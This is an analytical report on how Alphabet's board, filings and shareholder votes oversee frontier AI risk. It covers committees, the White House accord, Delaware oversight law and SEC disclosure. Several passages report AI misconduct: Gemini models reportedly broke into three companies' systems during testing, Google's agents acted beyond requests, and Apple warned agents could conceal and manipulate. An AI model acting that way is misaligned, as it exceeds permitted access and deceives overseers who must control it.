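The board has ten members, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Seven are independent under Nasdaq rules. The other three are Sundar Pichai and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

Until October 2025, a single Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw most kinds of risk. *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (Investor Alliance for Human Rights, 2023) quotes the committee's remit, which included financial and operational risks, data privacy, competition, and civil and human rights, but did not mention AI. In a later paper, the Investor Alliance argued that AI was important enough to be named explicitly.

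On 22 October 2025 the board turned the old committee into the Audit Committee and gave oversight of legal, policy, reputational and operational risks to a new Risk and Compliance Committee (the Risk Committee). The examples in the last column below are illustrative and do not come from Alphabet.

| Body | Members | Main risks | Example involving frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | All ten directors | Strategy, product innovation, major lawsuits, data privacy and cybersecurity | Theft of a model's weights |
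| Risk Committee | Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez, Robin Washington | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks; compliance with the law | A breach of California's AI safety law |
| Audit Committee | The same three | Financial matters; reliability and capacity of infrastructure | An outage that takes Gemini offline |
| Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee | Washington (chair), John Doerr, Ram Shriram | Pay, succession, workplace culture | Retaliation against staff who raise safety concerns |
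| Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee | John Hennessy (chair), Frances Arnold | Make-up and effectiveness of the board | A lack of directors who understand AI safety |

A fifth committee, made up of Page, Brin and Pichai, held no meetings in 2025.

#### The shareholder settlement

The Risk Committee grew out of a lawsuit in which shareholders claimed that Alphabet's leaders had exposed the company to antitrust penalties. According to Kohler's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight*, Alphabet proposed a settlement that paid shareholders nothing but committed the company to spend $500 million on compliance and to move overall risk oversight from the audit committee to a new "risk and compliance committee". The board created a committee with the same name and purpose that October.

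In his letter to shareholders the following April, board chair Hennessy presented the committee as an improvement the board had chosen to make. He did not mention the lawsuit but connected the change to generative AI and the "unique issues posed by emerging technology."

#### Whether the Risk Committee covers AI

The charter of Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee does not mention AI, safety or any kind of model. The committee covers frontier AI only when it creates a legal, policy, reputational or operational risk. That condition is easy to meet, since a model that helped with a biological attack would create all four. When shareholders proposed adding AI to the Audit Committee's charter in 2026, the board replied that the Risk Committee already dealt with AI risks "as needed".

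Under another clause of the charter, the Risk Committee is not responsible for any risk that the full board oversees directly. In the same reply, the board wrote that the full board maintains "ultimate oversight of AI strategy and risk". Read strictly, these statements could leave the committee with little formal responsibility for AI. Alphabet probably doesn't intend that, but naming frontier AI in the charter would settle the question.

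The board defends general wording by arguing that AI affects too much of the company for any single committee to cover, and that broad categories let committees respond as risks change. This argument is fair for AI as a whole but weaker for the severe risks in the Frontier Safety Framework, which are few, clearly defined and need technical knowledge to assess. A full board discussing AI strategy will also spend much of its time on products, competitors and data centres.

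Neither current charter mentions civil and human rights, which the old committee covered before the October 2025 change. The board now describes the human rights risks of AI as a matter for all directors.

#### Powers and experience

The Risk Committee can investigate any matter, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Managers with authority over risk or compliance may contact the committee's members directly at any time.

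Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* requires the committee to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for employee complaints, but only about accounting, auditing and internal controls. The Risk Committee's charter does not require a similar channel for complaints about model safety. Google says it has other channels for raising concerns, but has not said whether safety complaints reach a director.

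The same three people run both committees, and all three have senior jobs in finance or corporate management. Chávez also has a doctorate in medical information sciences. Hennessy, a computer scientist, and Arnold, a biochemical engineer, are on neither committee, although the board cites its own scientific depth as a reason not to change the charters. They can still attend committee meetings, which are open to all Alphabet directors.

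The Audit Committee met 13 times in 2025. The Risk Committee, which had existed for about ten weeks by the end of the year, met once. Its charter requires at least four meetings a year.

### The AGI Futures Council

The AGI Futures Council also involves directors, but it is not a committee of the board. It makes recommendations to the board and management and has no role in approving launches.

Google lists four of the council's subjects:

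- spreading the benefits of AGI widely
- priorities in technical safety and security
- ambitious scientific projects
- progress towards national and international standards

Google has not published the names of the council's members, how often they meet or anything they have recommended. The board did not mention the council when it described its oversight of AI to shareholders in 2026. In reply to a separate proposal on misinformation, the board referred only to "various internal committees" that include senior managers and directors.

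The council could still be useful, because directors who hear regularly from researchers are more likely to ask good questions when a safety report reaches them. But outsiders cannot tell whether the council has ever changed a decision, and only one of its four listed subjects is mainly about danger. The directors on it also help managers shape plans that the board must later judge.

Demis Hassabis would be an obvious member of the council, given his new job. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai announced that Hassabis would become Alphabet's chief scientist so that he could work full-time on "actively shaping the future of AGI". The announcement did not mention the council.

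### What a director would see, and when

The framework mentions this level of the company once, in its section on updates. Google DeepMind will review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think that its adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". Staff assess whether the framework still suits the risks and whether Google has followed it. "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the assessment and any new version.

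The wording differs from "the appropriate governance function", which approves releases. "Corporate governance" usually refers to a company's board and its committees, which suggests that at least one committee of directors, most likely the Risk Committee, receives the assessment. But Google also uses the heading "Governance Forums" for its internal launch reviews, so the phrase could mean a group of managers.

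Even on the more generous reading, these bodies "review" the assessment but do not approve it. Google sets no deadline for sending it to them and does not say what happens if they object.

Timing is also a problem. If Google's next review comes a year after version 3.1, directors will receive it around April 2027. Directors relying on it would learn whether staff had followed the rules for Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon about half a year after the first outside users received those models.

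They have other sources of information:

- Management carries out a company-wide risk assessment every year, designed to show the board the most critical risks.
- The Risk Committee receives reports from management "as necessary or appropriate".
- The same committee reviews what Alphabet tells investors about risk before publication.
- Committees report to the full board when appropriate, and AI strategy is a regular subject at board meetings.

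None of these rules requires staff to give directors a model's capability assessment or safety case, or to tell them that a model has reached a critical capability level. Google says it aims to warn governments about a dangerous model, but it states no such aim for its own board. Managers would presumably tell the directors about such a model, but the managers would decide when and in how much detail.

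Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind and reports to Pichai, is responsible for developing Gemini, for frontier research and for the Gemini app. Unless staff go directly to the Risk Committee, news about a model's safety is likely to pass through managers who want to release it.

A reorganisation in September 2026 may have made this worse. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google planned to move a team of about 90 working on AI responsibility out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, closer to the company's lobbying. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Separating the team from the people who build the models could help, but a department that argues Google's case to governments has its own reasons to play down bad news. The team would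 be better placed if it reported to the Risk Committee.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the one-page text. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

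1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives the auditors' reports and ensures that problems are dealt with.

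The fourth layer goes further than the framework by publicly committing Google, for the first time, to send reports on the safety of its models to independent directors. The first layer also covers models that break into other systems, as Gemini models reportedly did to three companies during testing.

But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no legal duty, penalties or supervising agency, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

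#### The comparison with financial controls

Pichai compared the new processes to the financial controls of large corporations, according to Prokerala's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). That comparison can be tested against Alphabet's own Audit Committee.

| | Audit of Alphabet's accounts | Audit of model safety under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | The Audit Committee | The company |
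| Who receives the results | The Audit Committee and the public | An independent board committee |
| Independence | Yearly review; auditors may not sell Alphabet services such as consulting on its financial systems | The auditor must be "independent" |
| Standards | Set by a national oversight board | For the companies to develop together |
| Personal responsibility | The chief executive and finance chief certify the accounts | None in the four layers |
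| Enforcement | Securities regulator and courts | None |

Safety audits are structured like financial audits, but financial audits are effective mostly because of the rules around them. Safety auditors do not yet have settled standards to rely on, partly because the science is young. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass an audit after very different tests.

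Alphabet could fix the most important weakness on its own by letting the board's Risk Committee hire the safety auditor. The committee can already choose and dismiss its advisers without management's consent.

#### Progress since September

On 3 December 2026 officials met the signatories, including Google, to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports what the White House announced:

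- By 31 December 2026, each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each would "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

At the time of the meeting, Alphabet did not appear to have publicly named the team, the auditor or the committee. The Risk Committee could take on the task without a new charter, because the board can assign it additional subjects. Google would also have to explain how the audit relates to the framework, which does not require one.

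### Directors' legal duty to monitor risk

Alphabet is incorporated in Delaware, as are many large American companies, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties. One of these is the duty of oversight. Its modern form comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over alleged illegal payments to doctors. The state's supreme court confirmed the rule in 2006 and described two ways to break it:

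- Directors completely fail to set up any system for reporting or controlling a serious risk.
- They have such a system but deliberately ignore what it tells them.

In both cases shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. A wrong or even careless decision isn't enough, and most such claims fail early. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to people harmed by its products.

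Two cases that survived motions to dismiss concerned product safety. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. The company's board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, although managers had received reports of contamination. In 2019, Delaware's supreme court let the case proceed. It held that general updates on operations did not replace a board-level system for monitoring the company's most critical safety risk. Two years later, a lower court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors to proceed, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people.

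#### When a frontier safety failure might count

Alphabet's directors would be hard to sue under the first test because they have a Risk Committee, a yearly risk assessment and regular discussions of AI. Shareholders could cite the Blue Bell decision to argue that discussing AI strategy is not the same as having a system for reporting dangerous models to the board. They could add that the board itself has called AI "fundamental to our core operations", which makes its safety harder to dismiss as a side issue. The directors' best answer would be minutes showing that the Risk Committee regularly received frontier safety reports.

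The second test depends on how directors respond to warnings. Suppose the yearly assessment told the Risk Committee that staff had repeatedly released models without the required tests. If the directors did nothing and one of those models then helped cause a disaster, shareholders would have a serious case. If the directors had instead asked for changes and received a plausible plan, they would probably avoid liability, even if the plan failed.

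It also matters whether the company broke the law. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a company whose software hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The directors' oversight had been poor, but the company had not broken any law on cybersecurity and the court found no bad faith. Judges are reluctant to punish directors for misjudging an ordinary business risk.

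Until recently, a frontier safety failure would have looked much like the SolarWinds case, since the framework was a voluntary policy. California's SB 53 changed that by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Google ignored its framework, it might now break the law, and directors who knew and did nothing would be in a much weaker legal position. The directors would probably face no liability if Google followed the framework but misjudged a model, however serious the harm.

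Regular audits under the accord would help directors show that they had a working system. The audits would also give them written warnings, so they could not later claim that nobody had told them.

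## AI risk in Alphabet's filings and statements to investors

Alphabet's Risk Committee reviews what the company tells investors about risk. Most of this appears in the Form 10-K, the annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in shorter quarterly reports. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements in these filings, so Alphabet has good reason to word them carefully. It writes about AI there in much more general terms than Google does in the Frontier Safety Framework.

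### What a listed company must disclose

The SEC requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment, and discourages warnings so general that any company could give them. In a quarterly report, the Form 10-Q, the company must add only material changes to these factors since its last annual report. The chief executive and the finance chief certify that, as far as they know, each report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing needed to keep it from being misleading.

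Many disputes depend on whether a fact is "material". In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In 1988 it told courts to judge whether an event that might never happen is material by weighing how probable it is and how much it would affect the company.

The main rule against fraud, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements and half-truths. Investors who sue under it must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them on a material point and that they lost money as a result. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors cannot use the rule to sue over a pure omission, even if the SEC required the company to disclose the omitted fact, although the SEC itself can still act.

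The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company's predictions in investor lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them. Alphabet invokes this law at the start of its annual report and refers readers to the risk factors. The risk factors are therefore partly a legal defence, which gives a company a reason to list many dangers, but no rule requires it to estimate how likely they are.

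A company must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general allows a delay. The theft of a frontier model's weights would very probably qualify. A Google model breaking into another company's network might not, because the SEC's definition concerns harm to the reporting company's own systems and data.

#### The Google+ case

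Shareholders have already sued Alphabet over an omission in its risk factors. In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in Google+, its social network, that had exposed users' private data. Its lawyers warned senior managers that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and the share price fell.

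A federal appeals court allowed the main claims to proceed in 2021, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as only a possibility when it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. By the same reasoning, a warning that serious AI incidents "may" occur could mislead investors if Google knew that one had already occurred with one of its models.

#### Statements on Google's websites

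In its annual report, Alphabet states that information on its websites is not part of the filing. Its list of sites includes the Google blog, where the company announced both versions of the AI Principles. The framework, model cards and safety reports are also outside the filing, and the executives' certifications do not cover them.

Rule 10b-5 can apply to Google's safety reports because it covers statements that reach investors by any route. The SEC relied on this when it sued SolarWinds in 2023 over a hack of the company. In 2024 a judge dismissed the claims about SolarWinds's risk factors but let the case continue over an allegedly false security statement on its website. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the SEC was right. By the same logic, a false claim in a Google safety report could lead to a lawsuit. A vague aim would be much harder to sue over, since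 courts rarely treat general expressions of good intentions as material.

### Alphabet's AI warnings since 2019

Alphabet first warned about the ethics of AI in its *Form 10-K* (2019), filed eight months after Google published the AI Principles. The warning was part of a longer passage about investment in new businesses.

| Filing | Wording | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Form 10-K, February 2019 | Products that use AI can raise "new or exacerbate existing ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges" | Ethics of AI |
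| Form 10-K, January 2024 | "Issues in the development and use of AI" | A risk factor devoted to AI, with liability under new laws |
| Form 10-K, February 2026 | "We are developing frontier generative AI models" | Frontier models, as part of the risk from competition |
| Form 10-Q, July 2026 | Liabilities from "the implementation of new regulatory requirements" | New rules as a cost of investing in new products |
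| Form 10-Q, October 2026 | Google's AI agents have done things in testing that nobody requested (press paraphrase) | Unintended behaviour by agents |

Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026) contains a shorter version of the sentence from 2019, in which Alphabet writes that new products that use AI "raise ethical, technological, legal, regulatory, and other challenges". It had written that they "can raise" challenges, so it now treats these as a fact. It has also added "regulatory" to the list, but still says only that its brands "could" be damaged.

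Alphabet's risk factor on AI is about 200 words long. It covers harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property, violation of publicity rights, defamation, data privacy, cybersecurity and the protection of minors. Alphabet warns of lawsuits, regulatory action and harm to its reputation. The company adds that it "may not be able to identify or resolve all AI-related issues" before they arise, and that unintended uses of its tools may affect human rights or employment.

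Elsewhere in the same filing, Alphabet acknowledges past problems. It writes that its devices "have had, and in the future may have, quality issues", and that its brands "have been, and may in the future be, harmed". The risk factor on AI has no similar wording, although Google had suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024, and apologised, after the app produced historically inaccurate images. Under the reasoning in the Google+ case, "have had" would be safer here too, though it would be hard to mislead investors about such a well-known episode.

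Alphabet's earliest warning was more modest than Microsoft's. In its August 2018 annual report, Microsoft told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that data sets might be biased. It also warned that its reputation could suffer if it offered AI that was controversial because of its effects on human rights, privacy, employment or other social issues. Alphabet's current warning includes nearly the same list, "human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns". Companies often use similar wording in their risk factors, partly because lawyers read other companies' filings and partly because a tested phrase is safe.

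Amazon's filing from early 2019 mentioned AI only as a subject on which the law was unclear.

### The framework and the principles in the filings

Alphabet refers to the AI Principles in one sentence of the business description in its 2026 annual report, writing that they guide the company and that its approach to AI "must be both bold and responsible". It does not summarise the principles there or mention that Google rewrote them the year before.

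Alphabet does not mention the Frontier Safety Framework or its critical capability levels (CCLs) in that description or in the risk factor on AI. It calls Gemini 3 its "most intelligent AI model yet" and praises its coding, but does not say that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the framework's alert threshold for cyber attacks three months earlier. Investors have to infer the framework's four risk domains from broader terms.

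| Risk domain in the framework | Nearest wording in the risk factor on AI |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Unintended "uses" of AI tools |
| Cyber | "Cybersecurity", which could mean attacks on Google or attacks with its models |
| Harmful manipulation | "Harmful content" and "inaccuracies" |
| Machine-learning research and misalignment | "Unintended consequences" |

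Alphabet also warns of "increased potential for misuse and abuse" through AI, but in a passage about spam and low-quality content.

"We" in the annual report means Alphabet and its subsidiaries, so the AI warning also covers Waymo and Isomorphic Labs, which the framework does not mention. Alphabet records frontier model development at the group level in its accounts, because the models serve several of its businesses.

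### The quarterly reports of 2026

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), signed on 22 July, revises several risk factors, covering investment, access to capital, privacy and the issue of new shares. AI comes up mostly as a cost. For example, Alphabet had guaranteed payments for other companies' data centres and might have to pay if a tenant failed. On privacy, Alphabet warns that AI increases the risk of "inadvertent disclosure" of confidential or personal data. The filing does not mention models that act against instructions.

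Three months later, Alphabet warned in its October report that AI agents built by Google had sometimes done things in testing that nobody had asked them to do, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. This followed press reports that Gemini models had broken into three companies during tests. In Rijo's paraphrase, Alphabet admits that something has happened, a point the court in the Google+ case considered very important. The warning doesn't specify which models were involved, how often this occurred or whether anyone suffered damage.

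The date Google learned of the intrusions would matter legally. If staff knew before 22 July, shareholders could ask why the July report did not mention them, and Alphabet could reply that the intrusions were not material. If staff found out later, the company's first regular opportunity to disclose them was in October.

Rijo's summary is much more precise about regulators. Alphabet recorded a $5.2 billion payment for the European fine over Android, and a $1 billion charge for two fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which Google appealed in October. Both matters are about competition. Accounting rules require a company to record a loss once it is probable and can be estimated, which is why a fine produces a figure and a model's progress towards a CCL does not.

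Apple gave investors a more vivid warning the same autumn, saying that AI agents could "conceal", "manipulate" and access systems without authorisation (Herrera, 2026, *Apple warns rogue AI agents could ‘conceal’ and ‘manipulate,’ causing unintended consequences*). This is closer than Alphabet's annual report to what Google's framework calls stealth, although Google has published far more than Apple about testing for it. Unlike Apple, which described possible behaviour, Alphabet described what its own agents had done.

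### Earnings calls and letters to shareholders

Alphabet's quarterly earnings calls with analysts begin with a legal notice. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), the head of investor relations asked listeners to "refer to our Forms 10-K and 10-Q, including the risk factors", and he used the same words the following April in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Transcript* (2026). The 1995 law lets executives make optimistic predictions aloud and rely on written warnings elsewhere, so they don't have to discuss the risks further on the call.

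After the notice, the earnings calls are quite different in tone from the risk factors. In February 2026 Sundar Pichai opened by calling the launch of Gemini 3 "a major milestone" (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026). In July he began with "exciting momentum" and AI investments that were "redefining what's possible" (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026).

On the October 2026 call, Pichai reported that developers' use of Gemini 4 Argon had grown three and a half times faster in its first week than their use of Gemini 3, according to Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. He also said that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search had used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. The only safety-related item in the article is that Gemini 4 Carbon would go to selected cybersecurity experts first. Alphabet's results statement also mentioned Carbon's advanced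 cybersecurity abilities together with its limited release, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). An investor could take this as a precaution or as evidence of a strong product.

The treatment of automated AI research shows the difference most clearly. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives told investors to expect rapid gains from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The framework lists the same process as a severe risk, with two CCLs. Two weeks before the call, Google had found in its Argon safety report that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end. That finding doesn't contradict the executives' forecast, which is about the future. But executives who expect such gains also expect to get closer to a CCL, and shareholders would have had to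 read the framework to know that.

The letters to shareholders are no more informative about dangerous models. Board chair John Hennessy presented the new Risk Committee in his. In the letter published with the annual report, Alphabet promised to "manage and invest in Other Bets responsibly", where "responsibly" refers to how it spends its money.

### Materiality and severity

In February 2023 Google published an advertisement in which its new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer about a space telescope. Alphabet then lost about $100 billion in market value in one day. The error harmed nobody, but it was material to shareholders because it suggested that Google was falling behind in AI.

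A severe but unlikely danger can be a large risk to the public and a small one to shareholders. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a model would contribute to a disaster that killed 100,000 people and cost Alphabet $200 billion, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. The expected annual cost to shareholders would be $200 million, less than 1% of the $26.2 billion that Alphabet earned in the third quarter of 2026. Courts do not judge materiality by expected cost alone, and a possible loss of $200 billion would concern most investors however unlikely it was. Still, shareholders cannot lose more than the value of their shares, so beyond a certain point a worse disaster would add to the public's losses but not to theirs.

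Investors see AI risk mainly as financial. After the October results, the shares fell more than 10% in late trading because of weak profit, slower growth in advertising and high spending. Bloomberg's analysis of the risks in those results, summarised in Novinky's *Výsledky Alphabet odhalily rizika spojená s investicemi do AI* (2026), focused on commitments of more than a trillion dollars, plus $98.5 billion that Alphabet might have to pay under certain conditions. A note from the British broker Hargreaves Lansdown, *Alphabet (Q3 Results)* (2026), called monopoly concerns a key regulatory risk and listed data privacy and intellectual property among the main risks for the technology sector.

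Legislation can bring the two measures closer together. California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Alphabet earns in about five minutes at its third-quarter rate. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $15 billion on Alphabet's current annual revenue of about half a trillion dollars. A serious breach of the European rules would be material to investors even if no accident followed.

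### Whether the filings should say more

There is a financial case for more disclosure, even for shareholders who don't care about the public. Alphabet expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Under the framework, Google may not release a model that has reached a CCL until a governance function has accepted the remaining risk. The company could therefore spend billions on a model and then have to delay it, restrict it or keep it from customers. The SEC wants companies to describe risks specific to their business, and this is one, but an investor reading about "unintended consequences" would not learn of it.

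Filings also have protections that Google's other safety documents lack. Executives certify the filings, the SEC can question their contents, and a false statement can be expensive. If Alphabet had to state each year whether any model had reached a CCL, it would need a reliable internal process for finding out.

The usual reply is that the information is already public. Anyone can read the Argon safety report for free, and professional investors can pay someone to read it for them. The Supreme Court also warned in its 1976 decision that too low a standard of materiality would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Alphabet's risk factors already fill about 14 pages.

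A more serious difficulty is that if Alphabet promised in its annual report to follow the framework, lawyers could use any departure from it as evidence in a lawsuit after a fall in the share price. Google might protect itself by making the framework vaguer or by publishing less about its tests. The SolarWinds case shows that companies already face this pressure over statements on their websites, but a formal promise to investors would increase it.

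Alphabet could avoid most of this with a short addition. It could name the framework in its risk factor on AI, explain that Google may delay or withhold a model because of it, and report whether that has happened. These are facts about the business, and disclosing them would not commit Google to any particular test or threshold. The argument about public information is also weaker here, because Google publishes reports on the models it releases, but investors have no comparable source on models it holds back.

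## Shareholder proposals on AI and the founders' voting control

Every year since 2023, shareholders have asked Alphabet at its annual meeting to disclose more about AI than its filings contain, and every AI proposal has failed. The vote results are a poor guide to what most investors think, because founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control more than half of the votes.

### How a proposal reaches the ballot

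Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a listed company must include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement. The shareholder must have held voting shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Each person may submit one proposal of up to 500 words per meeting. Alphabet's deadline for the 2027 meeting is 25 December 2026.

A place in the proxy statement matters because most shareholders vote in advance on the items printed there. A proposal about AI apps on Android, presented from the floor at the 2025 meeting, received 342 votes out of 12.5 billion, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025).

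Most shareholder proposals are advisory. Delaware law gives the board the power to run the company, so proponents usually "request" a report or a policy, and the board could legally ignore even a majority vote.

A company may leave a proposal out on several grounds, including these:

- It concerns ordinary business and raises no significant policy issue, or it tries to micromanage the company.
- The company has already substantially done what the proposal asks.
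- Shareholders gave too little support to the same subject in recent years. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more.

Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether it agreed that they could exclude a shareholder proposal, and proponents could argue against exclusion at little cost. In February 2025 the staff made exclusion easier by returning to an older test of whether a policy issue is significant to the particular company. AI would probably pass that test at Alphabet, whose board calls AI fundamental to the company's operations.

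The larger change came in November 2025, when SEC staff announced that they would stop judging most exclusions of shareholder proposals for the season ending in September 2026. A company still had to give notice, but it could decide for itself whether it had a reasonable basis. A proponent who disagreed had to sue, which is expensive for a small fund that wants a non-binding vote. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had also suggested that Delaware law might not entitle shareholders to make advisory proposals. If that view prevailed, it would remove nearly every proposal discussed here.

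Alphabet printed ten shareholder proposals in 2026 and twelve in 2025. The SEC's new approach may have discouraged some proponents, but the difference is too small to show that it did.

### The three classes of shares

| Class | Votes per share | Shares, April 2026 | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.82 billion | 41.1% |
| B | 10 | 0.84 billion | 58.9% |
| C | 0 | 5.46 billion | 0% |

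Alphabet's Class A and Class C shares trade on the stock market, but its Class B shares, most of which the founders hold, do not. According to Alphabet, Page had 27.4% of the total voting power in April 2026 and Brin had 25.3%, a combined 52.7%. Together they own about 11% of the shares that carry votes. BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Alphabet listed, had 2.5% of the voting power.

Alphabet pays its employees partly in Class C shares, which carry no votes. Rule 14a-8 allows only holders of voting shares to submit proposals, so an engineer who holds only Class C can neither vote on Google's military contracts nor propose a vote on them.

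### The proposals and the board's replies

In 2023 shareholders voted on proposals about Google's algorithms and targeted advertising. The 2024 ballot included board oversight of AI, misinformation from generative AI, and AI-driven advertising. In 2025 there were four proposals on AI or closely related subjects, and Alphabet (2025) recommended a vote against every shareholder proposal that year. Counting abstentions as votes against, as Alphabet does, the results were:

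- a human rights assessment of AI-driven targeted advertising: 14.3%
- a report on oversight of the data used for AI: 12.3%
- a report on how Alphabet assesses human rights risks in conflict-affected and high-risk areas: 4.5%
- a report on the risk of discrimination in generative AI: 0.5%

#### Board oversight of AI

In 2026 the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian group, submitted a proposal on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. SHARE asked the board to add AI to the Audit Committee's charter, with formal oversight of responsible development and of risks to human rights. It objected that the board had removed human rights from its committee charters the previous October, and named Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that had assigned AI to a board committee. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) urged other shareholders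 to support the proposal.

The board defended its existing committees and its own expertise. It also said that Google was one of the first companies to publish AI principles, in 2018, and that the company publishes annual reports and model cards. It did not mention that Google had since rewritten the principles. Publishing model cards is also a weak answer to SHARE's question about which directors are responsible.

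The proposal received 3.7% of the vote. SHARE may have lost votes by choosing the Audit Committee when the new Risk and Compliance Committee was a more natural place for AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the vote count, suggests that the proposal had already led Alphabet to create the new committee. The timing makes this unlikely, because SHARE was partly objecting to the October reorganisation. The committee also matched one that Alphabet had agreed to create when it settled a shareholder lawsuit.

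#### Misinformation from generative AI

Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian fund manager, asked the board to commission an outside assessment of what more the company could do about false information. It cited lawsuits in the United States and Brazil over false statements by Google's AI. Google had also withdrawn its Gemma model from AI Studio after a US senator complained that the model had invented criminal allegations about her. Vancity also cited NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news and found that Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time.

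The board replied that the AI Principles guide the company's work. It listed content policies, terms of service, filters, watermarks and more than 350 red-team exercises. It also mentioned the outside testers Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Their work mainly concerns severe risks, so it is poor evidence that the Gemini app gives accurate answers about the news.

Neither side had the most useful number, which is how often ordinary users receive false answers. NewsGuard's figures come from tests with known falsehoods, and the board counted exercises without giving an error rate. An outside assessment could have measured that frequency.

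The proposal received 9.3% of the vote. The European fund managers Comgest, Kutxabank Gestion and Anima had declared their support in a database of voting intentions kept by PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment.

#### Surveillance and military use

No proposal on the 2026 ballot addressed the weapons pledge that Google had dropped from its principles. The closest was a proposal from Zevin Asset Management, an American investment firm, on behalf of two shareholders. It called for a report on how gaps in Google's control of customer data could help governments with surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting.

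Zevin's main example was Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with Israel. Zevin argued that Google had accepted terms limiting its ability to restrict the government's use of the service, and that this appeared to conflict with Google Cloud's acceptable use policy. Zevin Asset Management (2026) also campaigned for the proposal before the meeting.

In its reply, the board cited the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), privacy reviews, public data on government requests, and a risk council at Google Cloud, but did not mention Nimbus. It also pointed out that Google may not use its cloud customers' data for its own purposes. These measures protect data from attackers, excessive official requests and Google itself. Zevin was also asking about a government that is itself the customer, and SAIF has no rules on which customers Google should accept or what they may do.

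The proposal received 6.0% of the vote. Alphabet published the text and its reply on 24 April 2026, three days before Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon. Shareholders voting on 5 June could have read about the agreement in the press, but the proposal could not mention it. Proposals are due about five months before the meeting, which makes the process slow for a subject that changes this quickly.

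#### Which of Google's rules the board cited

Two other proposals in 2026 concerned AI. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, asked for a yearly report on the risks of using outside data improperly to build AI. Inspire Investing asked for one on water use and AI development.

| Subject in 2026 | Board's main argument | Google AI rules and reports cited | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
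| Data used for AI | Google already tracks and governs the data | Secure AI Framework | 12.2% |
| Misinformation | Existing policies and testing address it | AI Principles, content policies, terms of service, progress report, model cards | 9.3% |
| Data privacy and surveillance | Existing controls and disclosures are enough | Secure AI Framework, progress report | 6.0% |
| Board oversight of AI | The full board already oversees AI | AI Principles, progress report, model cards | 3.7% |
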